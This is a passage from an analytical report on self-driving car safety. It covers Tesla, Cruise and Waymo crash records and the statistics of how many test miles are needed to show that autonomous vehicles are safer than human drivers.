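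The ninefold figure is therefore unreliable. The rate for all nine crashes does look worse than the estimate of one per 200,000 miles, even at the favourable end of the interval, but it is unclear whether that estimate includes scrapes as slight as these. The same is true of Tesla's figure for human drivers, which TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* gives as one minor collision per 229,000 miles.

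Comparing Tesla's cars with another supervised fleet is more informative. Waymo's cars in Phoenix had 18 contacts of any severity in about 6.2 million miles, nearly all of them supervised, or one per 340,000 miles. Tesla's cars in Austin had four to six times as many per mile, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Tesla may also have left out some very light contacts that the reporting rules exempt. However, the streets differed, and Waymo's safety drivers had a steering wheel in front of them.

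The crash counts also leave out crashes that the monitors prevented. As Electrek noted when Tesla first announced a mileage figure, Tesla has published nothing on how often its monitors stop a crash, so it is unclear whether the cars would have done slightly worse or much worse without them.

### Tesla's driverless figures and the Cybercab

Tesla began removing safety monitors on 22 January 2026. In October it published a safety report that listed no injuries, air-bag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 air-bag deployments, and slightly more than 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*.

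If 9.1 is the right number of injury crashes to expect from human drivers, they would have none by luck about once in 9,000 tries. They would have no air-bag deployments about once in 60. The lack of pedestrian and cyclist collisions means very little, since an average human driver would also have had none about 60% of the time. The human benchmark is Tesla's own, and the injury result would be impressive only if that benchmark fitted the slow streets and parking lots where these cars mostly drive.

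The report excludes all miles driven with a safety monitor, so it omits both injuries from July 2025. It also excludes Tesla's test cars with steering wheels and the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law still requires a safety driver. It therefore contains no information about how dangerous Tesla's supervised testing has been.

Even Tesla's count of zero injury crashes in driverless operation is in doubt. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, divides the company's 43 robotaxi crash reports through September into 19 with monitors and 24 without. One of the driverless crashes, in August or September, sent someone to hospital. Tesla may define an injury crash differently, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. Adding that crash would still leave Tesla's rate well below its own human benchmark. Motorhead also puts the driverless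 distance at nearly 2 million miles through September, so about a third of Tesla's 3.1 million miles came after the period covered by the public crash reports.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These two-seat cars have no steering wheel or pedals, but Tesla also runs test versions that have both, with a human driver. By the end of that month, federal data listed eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved cars in the Austin robotaxi operation, one of which had a safety monitor on board. These four crashes happened at 5 mph or less and caused no injuries. The other four involved test cars with human drivers. The details come from AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, which its editors say they produced with AI. But UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* repeats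 the same main facts from Electrek.

| Place (September 2026) | Speed before the crash | Other vehicle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, highway | 53 mph | Car | Unknown |
| Austin, highway | 5 mph | SUV | Minor injury, hospital |
| Lehi, Utah, intersection | 11 mph | SUV | Minor injury, no hospital |
| Tampa, highway | 0 mph | Car | Property damage |

Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four crashes, so nobody outside the company and NHTSA can tell who was at fault, who was hurt, or whether the safety driver tried to take over. The Philadelphia crash could be the most serious of the eight or a scrape between two cars moving in the same direction.

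Tesla files these cars under Level 2, and companies don't have to report minor Level 2 crashes. Two of the four crashes involved no hospital visit and no pedestrian or cyclist, so Tesla presumably had to report them because an air bag went off. Lighter collisions of the same test cars may never become public. A low count for these cars therefore isn't comparable to a low count for the robotaxis, whose reports include a car touching a dumpster at 1 mph.

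NHTSA's investigation of the Cybercab concerns its certification. According to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), the agency ordered Tesla in September to state under oath how a car without a brake pedal meets the federal brake standard and whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify it.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car, owned by General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, braked, hit her and stopped. According to the California DMV's suspension order, the car then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

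Cruise explained the second movement in a recall notice for 950 vehicles that it filed with NHTSA the next month. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response was to move the car out of traffic. That response is sensible after a sideswipe, but here it dragged the person under the car. The human driver caused the first impact, which might have been very hard for anyone in the next lane to avoid, but the automation alone caused the dragging.

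The DMV said Cruise met with DMV officials the next day and showed them video that ended at the first stop. The department said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that employees had meant to play the full video in meetings with regulators but had connection problems, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud.

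On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, and the company soon stopped driverless service nationwide. Cruise had left the dragging out of its early crash reports to NHTSA, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors that November, it admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

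Nearly everything the public knows about minor crashes comes from the companies' own descriptions. In this case, officials had reason to press for the video because a woman was badly hurt in the middle of a city. People are much less likely to notice if a company leaves something out of its account of a scrape in a parking lot.

### The Santa Monica collision and other driverless crashes

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She fell, walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911.

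Federal accounts differ on where the girl came from. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a defect investigation five days after the collision, describes a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. In March, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gave a preliminary account, based on video, of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. A careful driver passing a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time might well expect a child to get out of one.

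The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet after leaving a 15 mph zone. Waymo said that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, a human driver would have hit the girl at about twice that speed. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include an impact speed.

Waymo's comparison may be right about the reaction once she appeared, but it doesn't cover whether 17 mph was too fast. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about the same distance as stopping from 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). If Waymo's figure is correct, a car going 15 mph that braked just as hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her. NHTSA is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution near the school. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

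People have also died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists a motorcyclist who hit a Waymo in Arizona in 2025, a pedestrian killed in Dallas in August 2026, and a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco that killed one person. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Of the 186 crashes it had reported in Los Angeles County in 2026, just over 80% caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury.

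### Why there is no rate of harm per supervised mile

Calculating a rate of harm requires counts of the harm and the miles driven for the same cars over the same period. No industry-wide count of either exists for supervised testing in the United States.

The bigger problem is mileage, which the Standing General Order doesn't collect. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), and even its figures leave out supervised driving. Tesla's supervised mileage in Austin had to be read off a chart. Tesla's Cybercab test cars are even harder to assess, because their crashes are recorded in the same Level 2 file as its customers' crashes. Motorhead counted 950 Tesla crashes with air-bag deployments in that file from the first nine months of 2026.

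The crash counts also have faults. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety discarded about a quarter of the reports they studied because the reports were duplicates or described events that happened off public roads or weren't crashes. Reports can't be screened this way when their descriptions are withheld. The reporting threshold also changed in June 2025, just before Tesla's first Austin crash reports, so Tesla's record isn't directly comparable with other companies' older records.

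A dollar threshold also makes reporting depend on how expensive a car is to repair. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that minor impacts can damage expensive sensors and push a crash over the limit. Tesla's cars carry no lidar, so if another driver caused the same bump, it might do $3,000 of damage to a Waymo and $600 to a Model Y, and only the Waymo crash would have to be reported.

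Suppose Herzberg's death is the only one supervised testing has caused. The death rate would be about twice the rate for human drivers if all companies together had driven 50 million supervised miles, and about half if they had driven 200 million. Even with a known mileage, the 95% interval for a single death runs from 0.03 to 5.6 deaths, which is far too wide to tell whether supervised testing is safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving.

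## How many miles and hours are needed to observe rare crashes

Years of driving without a death may not be enough to show that a self-driving fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do. The best-known calculation of how long cars must be driven to show this came more than twenty years after computer scientists made a similar calculation for aircraft software.

### The same problem in aircraft software

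Around 1990, the usual requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the requirement was so strict. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems. The requirement was reasonable, but they doubted that anyone could show that a system built on complex software met it.

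In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They treated a program as a black box that receives one input after another. If it fails on each input with the same small probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. To see one failure, a tester would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow a test of more than ten copies.

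Fixing faults during testing makes the program better, but it doesn't much shorten the testing needed to prove the program reliable. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time, after 40 failures, was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the ones that rarely appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

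Redundancy can reduce the testing needed if the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program and the system acts on the majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. The tester then needs to check only the one-in-a-million rate of each version. However, Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Without independence, the tester has to measure the joint failures directly, which takes about as long as testing the whole system.

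Littlewood and Strigini also consider someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate. After seeing the system run for 1,000 hours without failing, this person should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, they would need to have seen it run for a billion. A tester who sees 1,000 hours without a failure and then expects a million is relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

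In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain that they had meant that every reliability claim, at every level of confidence, requires a certain amount of failure-free operation, and that readers could judge for themselves whether that amount was feasible. They reject other writers' later interpretation that they had set a fixed limit on how much reliability a test can show.

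Cars are easier to test than aircraft because a company can run many of them and the safety standard they are compared against is lower. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, human drivers in the United States cause about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli use the term *ultrareliability* for systems with fewer than one failure per 10 million hours, so a car that merely matches human drivers falls just outside the range they considered infeasible to verify by testing.

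### Driving without a single death

Kalra and Paddock brought this kind of calculation to a wide audience in their 2016 RAND report. They begin with the most favourable case, in which the cars have no failures at all during the test:

*C* = 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ

Here *F* is the failure rate per mile that the fleet has to beat, *n* is the number of miles it drives without a failure, and *C* is the confidence level. A fleet whose failure rate is exactly *F* has a probability of 1 − *F* of driving one mile without a failure, and a probability of (1 − *F*)ⁿ of driving *n* miles without one. If the probability for *n* miles is 5%, a fleet with a higher failure rate has an even smaller chance of driving that far without a failure. A confidence level of 95% means that a tester who passes every fleet that drives *n* miles without a failure will wrongly pass a fleet with a failure rate of *F* or higher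 at most 5% of the time. It describes how reliable the procedure is over many tests and doesn't give the probability that a particular fleet is safe.

Solving for the distance gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. When *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95% confidence the distance is roughly 3/*F*. In other words, the fleet has to drive without a failure for three times the average distance between failures at the limit. Human drivers average 92 million miles per death, so the fleet needs 275 million miles without one. For reported injuries it needs 3.9 million miles, and for reported crashes 1.6 million.

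At 25 mph, driving 275 million miles takes 11 million hours. Kalra and Paddock imagine a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night all year. It would cover 21.9 million miles a year and finish in 12.5 years. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die on average over the 275 million miles.

The distance required depends on how much confidence the tester wants. It is 422 million miles for 99% confidence and 64 million for 50%. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, but applied to whole cars, that standard would let a fleet as deadly as human drivers pass half the time.

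The distance needed also depends on the death rate chosen as the limit. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers at around 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. Using the ends of this range as limits gives distances of 272 million and 214 million miles, respectively. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a stricter limit of 0.71, half of a human rate of 1.42, and doubles the resulting distance to 844 million miles as a safety factor. Doubling the distance has the same effect as raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.75%, so it is simpler to choose the confidence level directly.

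The formula can also be used to calculate an upper limit on the death rate from an existing driving record. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. At 95% confidence, this shows only that their death rate was below 230 per 100 million miles, which is about 200 times the human rate. Safety drivers supervised those miles, so the limit applies to the car and its safety driver together.

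A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 78% chance of failing. To have an 80% chance of passing, a fleet would need a death rate about 93% below the human one.

### Measuring the rate itself

Even a very good fleet will have deaths if it drives far enough. The natural estimate of its death rate is *x*/*n*, the number of deaths divided by the miles driven. But the number of deaths varies by chance. If crashes are independent and the underlying rate is constant, the standard deviation of the count is about the square root of the count. A fleet that expects 100 deaths will typically have between 90 and 110.

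A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side, which as a share of the count is 1.96/√*x*. For a chosen margin *δ*, the number of deaths the tester has to observe is

*x* = (1.96 / *δ*)²

and the distance is that number divided by the assumed death rate. To know the rate to within 20%, *δ* is 0.2 and *x* comes to 96 deaths. At the human death rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 352 million hours, and the 100-car fleet would need 400 years. All the drivers in the United States cover nearly that distance in a day.

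Even after 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles, the estimate is fairly loose, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.31 deaths per 100 million miles. Halving the margin of error from 20% to 10% requires observing four times as many deaths, 384, over 35 billion miles.

Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths however safe the cars are, so a safer fleet has to drive further to reach that number. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would need to drive 44 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that the better self-driving cars get, the harder it becomes to measure how good they are. This applies when the rate has to be estimated that precisely. For a very safe car, it is usually enough to know that the rate is well below the human one, which takes much less driving.

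### Showing that the cars are safer than people

A tester comparing the fleet with human drivers can make two errors. The first is declaring the fleet safer when it isn't, and a 95% confidence level limits the chance of that to 5%. The second is missing a real improvement. The power of the test is the probability of detecting an improvement of a given size, and Kalra and Paddock set the power at 80%.

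Call the human death rate *H* and the fleet's true death rate *λ*. Over *n* miles, human drivers would be expected to cause *Hn* deaths and the fleet *λn*. The difference between these two numbers has to be large compared with the chance variation in the fleet's count, which is about √(*λn*). On the normal distribution, the usual bell curve, 95% confidence corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations and 80% power to 0.842. The requirement is therefore

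(*H* − *λ*)*n* = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(*λn*)

and solving it for the distance gives

*n* = *λ* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*)]²

If the fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, *λ* is 0.872 per 100 million miles and *n* is 11.3 billion miles. Driving that far would take 454 million hours, or 518 years for the 100-car fleet. The expected number of deaths over this distance is 124 with human drivers and 99 with the fleet. If the tester drops the 0.842, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but a fleet that is 20% safer then has only an even chance of passing.

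The table gives all three calculations at 95% confidence, with the time for 100 cars in brackets.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
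| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11.3 billion miles (518 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The required distance depends more on the size of the improvement than on anything else in the formula. If *A* is the improvement as a fraction, so that *λ* = (1 − *A*)*H*, the distance is proportional to (1 − *A*)/*A*². Halving a small improvement therefore makes the test a little more than four times as long. For an improvement of 5%, the distance is 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years. For an improvement of 50%, the distance is 1.1 billion miles.

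These figures treat the human death rate as known and fixed, which Kalra and Paddock acknowledge is optimistic. Companies and regulators want to compare the cars with future human drivers, but the human rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. If it fell by another 10% while the fleet's rate stayed at 0.872, the fleet's advantage would shrink from 20% to 11%, and the required test distance would grow from 11.3 billion to 45 billion miles.

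A company could also test over fewer miles if the public would accept cars that might be slightly worse than human drivers. It could then run a non-inferiority test, which only has to show that the cars are not worse by more than an agreed margin. With a margin of 20%, and cars that are actually 20% better than human drivers, the same formula gives 2.8 billion miles instead of 11.3 billion. Whether anyone should accept that margin is a political question.

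### Where the formula breaks down

For large improvements, the formula gives distances that are too short. If a fleet's true death rate per mile is 80% lower than that of human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles as enough to show that the fleet is safer. But the test requires 275 million miles even if the fleet has no deaths at all. Over 177 million miles, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have no deaths 14% of the time, nearly three times the 5% that the test is supposed to allow.

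The mistake comes from using the bell curve for very small counts. The fleet in this example expects 0.4 deaths in 177 million miles, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a good part of the bell curve lies below zero. Kalra and Paddock say that the approximation is suitable when more than 30 failures are expected. Their formula for comparing the fleet with human drivers meets that condition only for improvements of up to about 31%, but they plot results for improvements of up to 90%.

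The exact method uses the Poisson distribution, which also gave the interval for Tesla's nine crashes. If the expected number of events is *μ*, the probability of exactly *k* events is e^(−*μ*) × *μ*ᵏ / *k*!, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (and 0! is 1). The tester decides in advance how many deaths to allow and finds the distance at which a fleet with the human death rate would have that many or fewer only 5% of the time. If no deaths are allowed, e^(−*μ*) must equal 0.05, so *μ* is 3.0. If one is allowed, e^(−*μ*) × (1 + *μ*) must equal 0.05, so *μ* is 4.7. Multiplying *μ* by 92 million miles gives the distance.

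| Deaths allowed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed | Chance that a fleet with 80% fewer deaths passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 87% |

To have at least 80% power, the test has to cover 578 million miles and allow up to two deaths. That is more than three times the distance the formula gives, and would take the 100 cars 26 years. The correction is small when the improvement is small, because the test then involves many deaths and the bell curve fits well.

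| True reduction in the death rate | Miles from the formula | Miles from the exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 223 billion |
| 10% | 51 billion | 55 billion |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million |

The correction strengthens Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that a 100-car fleet could not practically show any improvement in the death rate between 5% and 90%. By their own formula, that fleet would need only about three years to show a 90% improvement, which a patient company might manage, but by the exact test it would need 20 years.

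The tester also has to set the number of allowed deaths before starting. Suppose a company chose the 275-million-mile test, which allows no deaths, and had one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the company can't then extend the test to 435 million miles and pass under the one-death rule, because that would give the fleet a second chance to pass by luck. With that option, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. With a further extension to 578 million miles and two allowed deaths, it would pass 9.4% of the time.

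ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when no part of the system has broken, uses the zero-death version of the test to decide when road testing may stop, because this version needs the fewest miles. But it is also the version that a good fleet is most likely to fail by bad luck. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers has a 45% chance of failing, and may then have to change the system and restart the test from zero.

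Even the exact test assumes a constant failure rate and independent failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings can violate both assumptions.

### Stricter targets, stated per hour

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, argue that self-driving cars should be a thousand times safer than human drivers because society is unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines. This would mean one death per billion hours of driving, compared with their estimate of one per million for human drivers. They based the target on the death rate associated with air bags and on aviation standards, and note that one in a billion is the probability that a wing will spontaneously come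 off an aircraft in mid-air.

At an average speed of 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. For a car that only matches human drivers, the same method gives 30 million miles, about a ninth of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculate. The estimates differ partly because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a human death rate of one per million hours, which at 30 mph is about three times the rate in the RAND report. They also use only the average distance between deaths, while 95% confidence requires three times that distance.

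The paper acknowledges that the shorter distance isn't proof. It shows that a car driven for exactly its average distance between accidents has at least a 13.5% chance of having none, so the test cannot reliably distinguish it from a car that never has accidents. The true chance is close to 37%. The paper's figure of 30 billion miles is best read as a minimum, and 95% confidence requires 90 billion.

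Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, arrived at the same target by considering a whole fleet. Concas and colleagues summarize the reasoning. If a million cars each drive one hour a day, the fleet drives a billion hours in 1,000 days. If people will accept one catastrophic failure in that time, the cars must average a billion hours between catastrophic failures. Human drivers would cause about 270 deaths in a billion hours at 25 mph. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet met the target would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 3,400 years for 100 cars. Koopman wrote in a mailing-list message, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), that their paper was finished before the RAND report became public, so the two groups seem to have worked on the problem independently.

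Americans drive so much that even if every vehicle met the target of one death per billion hours, about 120 people would still die each year, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. The target's weakness is that it rests on a guess about what the public will accept. It would also be a poor condition for allowing cars on the road. A car that caused one death per 37 million hours would be ten times safer than a human driver but would still miss the target by a factor of 27. If regulators kept it off the road until it met the target, people would die in crashes that it would have avoided.

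Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used the 30 billion miles to argue that statistics from road testing cannot show that self-driving cars are safe, and to promote their own mathematical model of safe driving. They say their approach needs only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to validate the sensors, partly because at least two independent sensing systems would detect each object. This is similar to the redundancy argument in aircraft software, and it has the same problem. Cameras and radar work in different ways, which helps, but heavy rain or an unusual object might make both fail at once. Confirming that such joint failures were as rare as the target requires would take another very long test.

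### What the RAND report concluded

Kalra and Paddock conclude that no realistic amount of test driving can show an acceptable death rate before self-driving cars go on sale, even if the cars perform perfectly. For injuries and crashes, they say that a few million miles could be enough in the best case, and that comparing crash rates with those of human drivers is possible but may take years. Fortune's (2016) claim that self-driving cars "can't be tested enough hours to determine their safety" is broader than these conclusions.

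The time needed depends on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. If they cut reported injuries by 80%, the exact test needs about 8 million miles, which 100 cars could drive in less than five months. For an 80% cut in reported crashes, it needs 3.3 million miles, or about two months. If the improvement is only 20%, both comparisons take years, so a company whose cars are only slightly safer might never be able to show with a test fleet that they cause fewer injuries.

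The time needed to gather evidence about deaths also depends on the size of the fleet. Three thousand cars driving round the clock could cover 275 million miles in five months. But a company with thousands of cars on public roads has largely released its product already, and the public is exposed to the risk while the company gathers the evidence. Driverless fleets have since covered hundreds of millions of miles as commercial services rather than as tests before release.

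Kalra and Paddock recommended that companies supplement road driving with methods such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios, and that governments write rules they can revise as evidence accumulates. Even with these measures, they expected some uncertainty about safety to remain when the cars reached the public.

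## What can make a mileage count misleading

RAND's formulas assume that the car stays the same throughout the test, drives without human help on the kind of roads where it will later be used, and crashes at random, with no crash making another more likely. Real test programs break all of these assumptions, though not always badly enough to make the mileage count worthless.

### Software that changes during the test

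Companies change the software throughout a test to fix the faults they find. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) noted in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* that because Google and Tesla both did this, the newest version of their software had driven fewer miles than the companies claimed. Google's total at the time was 1.9 million miles.

On the strictest view, the mileage count restarts at zero with every new software version. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning software means repeating the whole test, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, puts software updates first in his list of threats to RAND-style calculations. He says in a mailing-list message that each update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience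 (Koopman 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

If the strict view is right and a company updates its software weekly, RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would drive only 420,000 miles with each version. That is about a quarter of the distance it would have to drive without a reported crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it crashes no more often than human drivers. A fleet of 3,000 cars would drive 12.6 million miles per version, which is enough to make the same comparison for crashes and injuries but less than a twentieth of the 275 million miles needed for deaths.

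Restarting the count after every software update would be too strict. A new version usually shares most of its code with the old one, and a corrected spelling mistake on the passenger's screen is no reason to discard 100 million miles. But engineers can't always tell what else a change will affect. When they retrain a neural network to handle roadworks better, it may also start to behave differently around cyclists.

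*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where it may be reasonable to treat a car's failure rate as constant despite software updates. The car might have a simple safety system, separate from the parts that use machine learning, that stops the car when something goes wrong. If engineers have verified that system thoroughly and don't change it, it may keep the car's overall failure rate low and steady while the rest of the software changes. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, since a new version may fail in ways the safety system handles less well.

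Zhao and colleagues argue that years of improvement in a company's cars don't show that the latest update was an improvement, and that a forecast based on the trend would miss a bad update until the next failure. Small doubts about each update also add up over a year. If a company is 99% sure that each weekly update does no harm, and the updates are independent, the chance that a year's updates were all harmless is only 59%.

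### How much old miles are worth after an update

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much of the old evidence carries over, as an alternative to starting from zero or counting every mile in full. They start from Bayesian inference, in which an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test and then updates these probabilities, called the prior, with the results. "95% confidence" then means a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit, unlike in RAND's calculation.

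When a test produces few deaths or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and no one can justify a complete prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only one or two statements about the failure rate. Of all the priors that fit those statements, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the cars cause at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. The least favourable prior puts this 90% on exactly a hundredth of the human rate and the other 10% on a rate barely above the human rate, since such unsafe cars are the hardest to detect. The odds that the cars are safe start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence takes odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the starting odds by about 2.1.

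Each mile without a death improves the odds a little. After *n* such miles, the test has multiplied them by

e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

where *p* is the human death rate per mile and *ε* is the rate 100 times lower. This reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that RAND requires. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the test takes 476 million miles.

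The reduction in required miles comes almost entirely from the prior. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the road test alone rules out very little. The initial 90% confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how anyone could justify such strong prior beliefs.

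If one death occurs, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. With that death counted, the least favourable prior is one in which safe cars almost never cause a death, so a single death is strong evidence that these cars are not safe.

After an update, the assessor also states how likely it is that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table assumes that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and that the assessor wants 95% confidence in the new one.

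| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed in total because the assessor's 90% confidence applied only to the old version. They claim only that the new version is probably no worse. If they could justify the same 90% confidence for the new version directly, they could ignore the old miles and test the new version for 69 million miles.

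If an assessor is 80% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, a very long record for the old version can even increase the miles the new one needs. The least favourable prior puts the other 20% on the possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver. That possibility becomes more plausible the longer the old version drives without a death.

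A company can therefore save a lot of driving by showing that an update did no harm, for example by running both versions of the software through the same recorded situations. But the method provides no way to tell 99% confidence from 80%, and the result depends on that difference. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, mention newer versions of the method that can also use an assessor's confidence that the software has no faults. These help when the updated software has driven few miles.

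### Easy roads, repeated routes and new places

A company can add miles quickly by driving on quiet roads in good weather. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call driving on empty roads "low value" because no other road users challenge the car's decisions. Suppose the automation fails once per million miles on easy roads and 20 times per million on difficult ones. If the company does 95% of its testing on easy roads, it will measure about 2 failures per million miles. If 30% of the miles in its later service are on difficult roads, the service will average 6.7 failures per million miles.

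Repeated routes can also make a mileage count misleading. Uber's fleet drove about 560,000 miles round its Tempe test loop before the fatal crash. The cars met a lot of different traffic, but always at the same junctions and with the same lane markings and signs. The mileage is therefore fairly good evidence about the cars' safety on that loop, but much weaker evidence about their safety in the rest of the city.

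The time of year and unusual traffic can also make a mileage count misleading. In their study of Waymo's cars in Phoenix, Schwall and colleagues used a full calendar year of supervised driving so that no season would be overrepresented. They left out the supervised miles from 2020 because the pandemic had changed the traffic.

The usual remedy is to count miles and failures separately for each kind of driving, then weight the results by how much of each kind the service will involve. Salako and Muhammad's example of a suitable category is city driving by day on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights, within a narrow range of speeds and with one software version. Conditions within such a category are fairly constant, but a fleet drives few miles in it. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death and 5% of them are in rain, it has driven only about 14 million miles in rain. On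 those miles alone, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is 20 times the human average.

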